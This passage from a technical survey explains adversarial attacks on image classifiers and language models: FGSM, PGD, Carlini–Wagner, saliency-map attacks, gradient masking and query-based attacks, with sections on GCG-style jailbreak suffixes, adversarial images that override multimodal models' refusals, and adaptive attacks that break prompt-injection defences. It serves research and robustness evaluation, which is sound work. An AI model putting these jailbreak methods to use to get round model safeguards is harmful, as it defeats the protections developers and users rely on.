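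Adversarial training reduced this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point. Without strong adversarial training, a trained network seems to keep much of the vulnerability it starts with. During training, the gradients shrank on the training pictures but grew on the test pictures, so measuring them on the training set would make a network look safer than it is.

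### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the max-norm case into an algorithm, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a picture $x$ with correct category $y$, the attacker computes the loss, runs one backward pass to the pixels, and shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its derivative:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

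To make the network output a particular category $t$, the attacker uses the loss for $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM finds the worst change within the budget for a linear classifier with two categories, but for a deep network the change it produces is a guess based on the gradient at the original picture.

The guess worked well against the networks of 2014. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits easily because nearly every pixel starts out black or white. A classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of them, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered pictures at $\epsilon = 0.1$, measured on rescaled pixel values.

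### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses one gradient for the whole step, although the gradient may change along the way. Suppose that changing one pixel by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\delta - 10\delta^2$. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is 1, so with a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves the pixel by the full 0.1. The linear estimate of the rise is 0.1, but the actual rise is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. An attacker who takes steps of 0.025 and recomputes the slope each time stops at 0.05, where the rise is largest, at 0.025.

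Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this for all the pixels at once:

1. Start from the original picture, usually with a small random change that is within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel by a step $\alpha$, smaller than $\epsilon$, in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. Do the same if it has left the valid range of pixel values.
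5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

The fourth step, the projection, depends on the norm. For a Euclidean budget, the attacker shrinks the whole change until its length is $\epsilon$. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, uses $\epsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and 100 steps by default. With these settings, a pixel could move a total of 25 times its budget, so the attack has more than enough steps to reverse direction if the gradient changes sign. The attack also takes about 100 times as much computation as FGSM.

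### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD start from a fixed budget and try to raise the loss as far as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search instead for the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen category $t$. The Euclidean version of their attack minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} S_i(x') - S_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

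where $S_i$ is the logit for category $i$. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's, and it becomes zero once the target is in the lead. A larger $\kappa$ forces the search to continue until the target leads by $\kappa$, which gives a more confident mistake.

To keep the pixels within the valid range, the attacker writes the altered picture as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every value of $w$, and searches over $w$ with ordinary gradient steps. The constant $c$ sets the weight of success relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the category does not change, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore try 20 values of $c$ by binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. They then round each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store,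 and if rounding spoils the attack, they repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

They tested seven choices of $f$, and the difference between logits was among the best. With randomly chosen target categories on MNIST, it always succeeded, while three choices based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$, or a millionth, near the original picture and about $1/2$ near the adversarial one. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the picture has moved. The factor $g(1-g)$ in the gradient formula of Biggio and colleagues causes the same problem, because it makes the probability gradient tiny when the model is confident. A difference between logits also cancels any function added to all of them, so the trick that Srinivas and Fleuret used against saliency maps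 does not affect this attack.

The max-norm version needs a different penalty. If the attack penalises only the largest change, it tends to alternate between two pixels, reducing the change to one while increasing the other, without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit below it. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this version could make the model output any chosen category by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which is invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner's attacks also succeeded on every picture against defensive distillation, which had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

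### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Some attackers would rather change a few pixels a lot than every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, adapted saliency maps for this purpose. An ordinary saliency map uses the derivatives of one output, but theirs uses the whole Jacobian to find pixels that raise the target category and lower the others. For each pixel $i$, let

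$$a_i = \frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j\ne t}\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The pixel's saliency score is $a_i\lvert b_i\rvert$ if $a_i$ is positive and $b_i$ is negative, and zero otherwise. Carlini and Wagner note that the attack normally computes this score from logits. With probabilities, $b_i$ would add no information, because probabilities sum to 1, so any rise in the target's probability means an equal total fall in the others.

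Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack chooses pixels in pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$, and another has $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$. Each scores zero alone, but together they have $a = 4.5$ and $b = -5.9$, for a score of 26.55. The version that brightens pixels runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current picture.
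2. Score every pair of pixels that is still available.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to the maximum value.
4. Remove them from the search, since they can't go any higher.
5. Repeat until the network outputs the target category or the number of changed pixels reaches its limit.

On MNIST, the attack made the network assign the digit to the chosen category 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Each altered digit took less than a second to make.

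Papernot and colleagues also started from a blank picture and found that the attack drew a recognisable digit for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. These shapes probably had more to do with how the attack chose pixels than with the network having learned what those digits look like. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks, none of the results was recognisable, and the network assigned the target labels to much smaller patterns that looked like nothing in particular.

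Scoring pairs becomes impractical on large pictures. Carlini and Wagner estimate that a 299 by 299 colour picture would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step. Their alternative first runs the Euclidean attack with every pixel free to change. It then freezes the pixel that contributes least to the result, measured by its derivative multiplied by its change, and repeats the attack on the remaining pixels. This measure is gradient times input with the original picture as the baseline, so the attacker is using an attribution method to choose which pixels to leave unchanged.

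### Success rates in 2016

Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on 1,000 pictures from each of two datasets, with randomly chosen target categories. They let each attack make as large a change as it needed. Each cell gives the average change in the successful cases, followed by the success rate.

| Attack | Measure of change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Largest change to a pixel value | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
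| FGSM in many small steps | Largest change to a pixel value | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, max norm | Largest change to a pixel value | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| Saliency map attack, using logits | Number of pixels | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels | Number of pixels | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean | Euclidean length | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) |

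Recomputing the gradient after each small step made the biggest difference. FGSM, which computes it once, reached the chosen category only about half the time, and almost never when the target was the hardest one for each picture. The version with many small steps always succeeded. The more elaborate max-norm attack made the change only slightly smaller still.

### Robust accuracy today

Researchers now usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. An attack may miss an adversarial example, so this figure may overstate a network's true robustness but cannot understate it. AutoAttack has become the standard test, but older attacks remain in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner as well as AutoAttack.

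AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a third gradient attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example, and one that uses only queries. A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows why the combination is useful. One of its face classifiers, trained with a method meant to protect the training data, kept 88.8% accuracy against the query attack but only 0.9% against each version of PGD, and no picture survived all four attacks.

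Ordinary networks have almost no robustness at the usual budgets. An undefended face classifier in the same work fell from 95.8% accuracy to zero at $\epsilon = 0.031$, or about 8/255. Much smaller budgets often cause large drops in accuracy too. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, fell from 71.9% to 16.7% under PGD and to 7.8% under AutoAttack at the smallest budget tested.

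Adversarially trained networks do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each test, alongside the best accuracy any ordinary model has reached on unaltered pictures.

| Test | Budget | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
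|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures after an attack that changes no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. The newest model listed is from 2024, so better ones may exist. Smaller networks do worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network trained with a fast form of adversarial training, which it describes as better than any published fast method.

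A perfect score may not be possible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with larger models and more data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They estimated from a small test that people's accuracy on the attacked pictures would also level off near 90%, because some no longer show the original object. If so, the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is closer to 15 percentage points than 25.

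Results from a single attack can still mislead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers under two attacks. The strongest classifier had 63.9% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack, while the weakest had 46.5% and 42.2%. PGD alone would have overstated robustness by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

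### Where the first-order picture fails

The dual-norm result is exact only for infinitesimal changes, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it works well for finite ones too. Across networks trained in several different ways, the average gradient size almost determined how vulnerable a network was, even to PGD. However, their test allowed changes of only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. FGSM's failures on chosen targets show that a single gradient can be unreliable for larger changes. PGD makes a new linear approximation at every step, so it still depends on gradients, though not on the one at the original picture.

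A small gradient at the original picture doesn't guarantee safety. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network with two inputs to output 1 only when both are close to 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the second input is near 0, the derivative is small, so the first-order estimate of the change in output is small too. An attacker who is allowed a large enough change can still move the input to the steep region. Some defences produce small or useless gradients without removing the vulnerability, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

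The loss can also mislead because it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes the loss and its gradient but leaves every decision unchanged, so a large loss gradient does not by itself show that a decision is easy to flip. In the four-input example, the ease of flipping the decision depended on the ratio of the score to the dual norm of its gradient, which would stay the same if the weights were multiplied by 10. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. A linear approximation therefore seems to describe logits much better than probabilities.

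Gradients at a test picture also give little information about mistakes far away from it. A network can resist small changes to ordinary photographs and still classify unusual pictures differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator and a search that needs no gradients to make 1,008 pictures for which pairs of robust classifiers chose different categories, then asked 60 people to choose between those two categories. Because the classifiers in a pair always disagreed, their rates of agreement with people had to average 50%, but people could have sided mostly with one of them. All four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, so none was clearly closer to people than the others. Another 17 robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other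 81.3% of the time.

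## Gradient attacks on language models

Projected gradient descent changes an input in small steps, which isn't possible with text. To change a prompt, an attacker has to replace a whole token with another, whose embedding may be far from the original's.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attacker can still use the first-order approximation to estimate what a swap would do. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the embedding at position $t$, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the current token $a$ and a possible replacement $b$. Then

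$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g_t\cdot(e_b - e_a).$$

One backward pass gives $g_t$ for every position, and multiplying each $g_t$ by the model's embedding table gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. This is the attribution patching formula with the replacement token in place of the second prompt, and the estimate is just as unreliable for large changes.

Suppose an embedding is a single number $z$ and the loss is $(z-1)^2$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 0.5, the slope gives an estimated fall of 1, and the true fall is 0.75. For a token at 3, the estimated fall is 6, but the loss rises by 3, so an attacker who trusted the estimate would pick the wrong token. With a pixel, the attacker could take a short step to 0.1 and compute the slope again, but there may be no token at 0.1.

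*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, deals with this by searching only near the current token, where it finds the estimate more accurate. An attacker who considers the whole vocabulary gets much worse estimates. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) took the tokens that the gradient ranked as most promising, computed the actual change in loss for each swap, and compared the gradient's ranking with the actual one. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The comparison covered only these top-ranked tokens, so the gradient could still be useful for separating promising tokens from hopeless ones.

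One way around the problem is to change the embeddings directly instead of the tokens. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found this easy in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, but it can't be done to public chatbots, because they accept text rather than embeddings.

Text also cannot be changed invisibly, since a reader can see any token that differs. This matters a lot for an attack on a text classifier, which has to preserve the text's meaning, or the "wrong" answer may become the right one. It matters less for an attack on a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests. As Zou and colleagues point out, no wording should produce the forbidden answer, so the attacker can add any text. The perturbation budget then becomes a limit on the number of tokens.

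### From HotFlip to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the swap estimate to attack a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into four categories. One forward and one backward pass were enough to estimate the best single-character change. Without gradients, the attack would have had to run the classifier with every possible character at every position. To find several changes that worked well together, it kept the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and computed new gradients for each.

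HotFlip fooled the classifier on 98% of articles. It could change up to 10% of the characters but needed to change only about 4% on average. In one case, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label for an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

The attack did far worse on a film-review classifier that read whole words. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and had a similar embedding. They found adversarial examples for 2% of the reviews that the classifier got right. The strict rules explain much of this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues also suspect that character models are more fragile. A character model computes a representation for any string, including misspellings,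 so an attacker has many more nearby representations to choose from.

HotFlip used the gradient to choose each change. AutoPrompt later used it only to shortlist candidates for one position, then ran the model on several of them and kept the best. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient at each step to shortlist replacements for every position the attacker controls. It then tests a random sample of these replacements with forward passes and keeps the one with the lowest true loss.

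Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with two methods that search over continuous values and convert the result into tokens. The table shows how often each method made a model output an exact string that it would normally refuse to produce.

| Method | Role of the gradient | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Adjusts probabilities over tokens | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | Adjusts embeddings, then moves to the nearest tokens | 0% | 0% |
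| AutoPrompt | Shortlists swaps at one position | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | Shortlists swaps at every position | 88% | 57% |

The methods that relied most on the gradient did worst. AutoPrompt and GCG use the same kind of gradient and tested the same number of candidates per step, so their results differ because they organise the search differently. The gap was smaller on an easier task, in which the model only had to attempt a harmful request. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time and GCG 99%.

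### How much work the gradient leaves undone

The original version of GCG runs for 500 steps. Each step computes one gradient and tests 512 candidates, so one attack takes 500 gradients and 256,000 evaluations of the model. Zou and colleagues describe these forward passes as by far the largest part of the computation. Projected gradient descent on an image also computes one gradient per step, but it takes the step without testing candidates.

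The gradient greatly reduces the number of replacements an attacker has to test. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every replacement at a single position for 500 steps would take 16 million evaluations, compared with 256,000 for GCG. Sometimes even fewer are enough. When Li and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 with an eighth of those 256,000 evaluations, its success rate fell only from 65.5% to 58.2%, and the time per attack fell from 49 minutes to 7.

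The attack chooses the final swap by computing the true loss with forward passes, so the gradient used to shortlist swaps doesn't have to be accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore skips the backward pass and uses a predicted gradient for the shortlist. A bad prediction wastes some evaluations but cannot by itself make the attack mistake a harmful swap for a good one.

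The best measurement of how useful the gradient's shortlist is comes from interpretability research, which uses the same search to explain models. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) looked for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to find out what the feature responds to. They took intermediate prompts from GCG runs, generated new swaps from the shortlist, and recorded which swaps increased the activation.

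A token near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with favourable gradients. These results fit Li and colleagues' finding that the gradient sorts the vocabulary roughly but is poor at ranking the best candidates. Many useful tokens, however, had unfavourable gradients, and those at the very bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting.

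Cardoso and colleagues also compared GCG with a search that uses no gradients and builds text from the model's own next-token predictions. GCG found the stronger activation for 56% of the 486 features tested. It did better on features in early layers, while the gradient-free search had a slight advantage in the last layers. A hybrid of the two beat GCG on 70% of features and the gradient-free search on 84%, so the gradient contributes something that the model's predictions do not. Activating a feature is a different task from overcoming a refusal, but the comparison suggests that the gradient's advantage on text can be fairly small.

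### When a failed attack proves little

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, against two of the best text attacks available before GCG. Even with 30 tokens to choose freely, the better attack produced toxic output in at most 8% of cases. This could have meant that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

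To evaluate gradient attacks, Carlini and colleagues built a set of tests that they knew had solutions. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million token sequences for each test and looked for ones that made it produce a very unlikely next token. They then asked each attack to find any sequence with the same effect. The stronger attack, ARCA, which uses gradients at several possible swaps, solved 11% of the tests, and GBDA solved 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 31% and GBDA 10%.

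The attacks were therefore too weak to show whether a model was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed against models with safety training, and GCG did so a month later. When GCG or one of its successors fails, the most likely explanation may still be that the search missed a solution. The failure of a strong attack on an image model is better evidence of robustness, though not proof.

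### Models that accept images

If a model accepts pictures, the attacker again has a continuous input to work with. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues studied, a vision network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another component converts these into vectors that the language model processes alongside its token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. Every stage from the pixels to the logits is differentiable, so the attacker can run one backward pass through the whole system and adjust the pixels directly. An outsider can therefore make what is in effect an embedding attack, which isn't possible through text input.

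Carlini and colleagues used ordinary projected gradient descent on images, starting from random noise. The attack made all four versions of the models they tested produce the chosen toxic output in 100% of cases, within 500 steps. The text attacks had mostly failed against Vicuna, the language model used in two of the systems. The difference in results therefore has more to do with the type of input than with the safety training.

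The attack did not tightly limit how far the picture could change, but the changes it needed were small. It eventually succeeded against every model. Attacking LLaVA took only a fifth to a third as much change as attacking the others, although all of them connect a vision network to a language model in broadly similar ways, so small design decisions can evidently make a large difference to how easy an attack is.

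Later, in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised a single image to override a model's refusals whatever the accompanying question. The image succeeded up to 93% of the time on some models and did better than text prompts designed to work on any request. The 93% is a best case and the result dates from February 2025, so it is weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026, but it shows that the vulnerability persisted beyond the first experimental systems.

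### Gradients against other attacks

The most thorough comparison of ways to attack defended language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). It covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developers forbid. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

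Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. One followed gradients, one used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and one evolved attacks by repeatedly altering the most successful ones. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they expected to work best and adapted it to that defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against one model trained to resist prompt injections, but the evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of cases.

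They call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work with the text itself. The linear estimate fails because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model. Cardoso and colleagues note that gradient searches also tend to produce gibberish, and a filter can look for such improbable text.

Nasr and colleagues report a gradient result for only one defence, RPO, and it complicates this verdict. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and its developers use a gradient search to find that text. The gradient attack broke RPO 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. This shows that a carefully adapted gradient attack can match the alternatives, though a single defence can't show that gradient attacks are reliable in general.

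Gradient attacks are also improving. In 2026, *Claudini* used AI agents to redesign the attack algorithms and reached 100% success on one adversarially trained model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Nasr and colleagues achieved their 96% against the same defence without gradients, but on a different test.

Attacks on image models rely almost entirely on the gradient. Nasr and colleagues recall that algorithms needing little computation, such as projected gradient descent, broke image defences far more effectively than any person could. On text, people do better than algorithms. In a subset of their tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A gradient makes a text attack more efficient by narrowing down what to try, but the attacker still has to do most of the searching and can often get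 ideas from other sources instead. Withholding gradients therefore hinders text attacks less than image attacks.

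## What can be done without gradients

A developer can withhold a model's gradients by keeping the weights private, or can build the model so that its gradients are useless to an attacker. Both steps make it harder to find the small changes to an input that make the model fail, but neither removes them.

A rough substitute for the gradient is often enough to find one. If an attacker moves the input a small Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, the loss rises by about

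$$\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2\cos\theta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the attacker's step. A step with a cosine of 0.1 gains a tenth as much as the best possible step, and the attacker can make up the difference by taking more steps. Attackers get such directions by repairing a gradient that a defence has spoiled, by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs, or by computing it on another model.

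### Defensive distillation

Gradient masking is a property of a model or defence that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the vulnerability. The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a protection for image classifiers. The defender trains two networks of the same design, and during training both divide their logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

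$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/T)}.$$

The first network learns from ordinary labels. The second learns from the first network's probabilities, which might show that a handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1. The defender then uses the second network with $T$ set to 1. Papernot and colleagues found that this procedure reduced the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$.

The reduction comes from the scale of the logits. A network trained with $T = 100$ learns logits about 100 times larger, to compensate for the softmax dividing them by $T$. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits for each picture summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Once the defender sets $T$ to 1, the softmax receives these large numbers undivided.

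If a network has two categories and their logits differ by 5, the category with the lower logit gets a probability of about 0.007. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises the difference to 500 and lowers that probability to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and usually the gradient too. But the multiplication doesn't change which logit is largest, so the same altered pictures still fool the network.

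Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the logits by $T$ again before the softmax. With two other small changes, the saliency map attack produced the chosen category for 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing about 36 pixels on average. The attack succeeded on only 86% of digits with an undefended network, but this comparison is a little unfair because they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks.

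Carlini and Wagner's later attacks use differences between logits, which avoids the softmax altogether. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distillation raised the average Euclidean change these attacks needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the same rescaling, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

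Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, examined the pictures this method produced from distilled networks. On two of their three datasets, most were identical to the originals because the gradients were zero, so the method changed nothing. When they altered pictures using another network's gradients, the distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse.

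### Repairing a masked gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attackers, but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, using a different workaround for each cause of masking.

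| What spoils the gradient | How the attacker gets a useful one |
|---|---|
| An operation with no useful slope, such as rounding | Run the operation normally in the forward pass, but replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass |
| Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of repeated computation, in which gradients vanish or explode | Rewrite the input in terms of other variables and search over those |

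Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the picture. Pixels at 0.23 and 0.231 both become 0.2, so the slope of the rounding function is zero there. But the rounded value is close to the original, so the attacker can treat the slope as 1. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture and uses it to change the original picture. After a few small steps, the pixel passes 0.25 and its rounded value jumps to 0.3.

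Each such step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them. The approximation also belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. (They call gradients of this kind "shattered", but the problem is different from the fluctuating gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues described.)

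Four of the seven defences that relied on gradient masking had 0% accuracy under attack when tested without added adversarial training. The other three had accuracies of 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not rely on masking used forms of adversarial training. Their accuracies were 47% and 15%, the second against smaller perturbations.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is masking its gradients. A single-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack that uses only queries may do better than a white-box attack. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. The success rate may also fail to rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, so a lower success rate means that the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

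Repairing a masked gradient used to require an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code, can do it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the published defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences and Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although the two did about equally well on the exercises.

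In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. When it could run a defence but not differentiate it, the obstacle was nearly always a non-differentiable operation with no obvious smooth replacement. In one case the agent wrote its own gradient function, which only returned the sum of the pixels.

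No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Some of the apparent resistance therefore came from outdated code. Each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

These scores are from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, given the attacks on language models that agents designed in *Claudini* a year later.

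### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker with black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, this takes 150,529 queries instead of one backward pass. *ZOO* (2017) uses two queries per value, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, which gives a more accurate slope. A full gradient for a 299 by 299 colour picture would take 536,406 queries this way, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

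*ZOO* avoids this by estimating the slope for a small batch of pixels, changing those pixels at once and moving on to another batch, with a preference for pixels that seem important. It minimises the loss of the Carlini–Wagner attack with log-probabilities in place of logits. Nothing is lost in the exchange, because the softmax divides every category by the same total:

$$\log P_i - \log P_t = S_i - S_t.$$

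A service that returns precise probabilities for all categories reveals every difference between its logits. In *ZOO*'s experiments, its attack was about as effective as the white-box attack it was based on but took longer.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies, needed between a hundredth and a thousandth as many queries as earlier methods. A common form of the estimate is

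$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_j) - f(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j,$$

where each $u_j$ is a picture of random noise and $\sigma$ is a small number. If adding the noise raises the output more than subtracting it does, that noise picture gets a positive weight in the sum. On average, the result equals the smoothed gradient that SmoothGrad computes.

A single estimate of the gradient is poor. With $n$ random directions and $d$ pixel values, the cosine between the estimate and a smooth function's gradient is typically about $\sqrt{n/d}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. For 50 directions and 150,528 values, the cosine is 0.018, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. A step along the estimate still raises the loss by about 2% as much as a step of the same length along the exact gradient, and the estimate takes 100 queries instead of 150,529.

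Attacks that use gradients remain far more efficient. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), projected gradient descent fooled an ImageNet classifier on 99.9% of pictures after an average of 20 gradient steps. Black-box attacks in the same comparison could use up to 10,000 queries per picture.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't estimate the gradient at all. It changes a randomly placed square of the picture by about as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if it helps. On ImageNet classifiers under the max norm, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack. Gradient masking doesn't affect it, because it compares outputs for clearly different pictures and never uses the slope at a point. It even outperformed white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks.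 AutoAttack uses it as its query-only attack, partly to check for masking.

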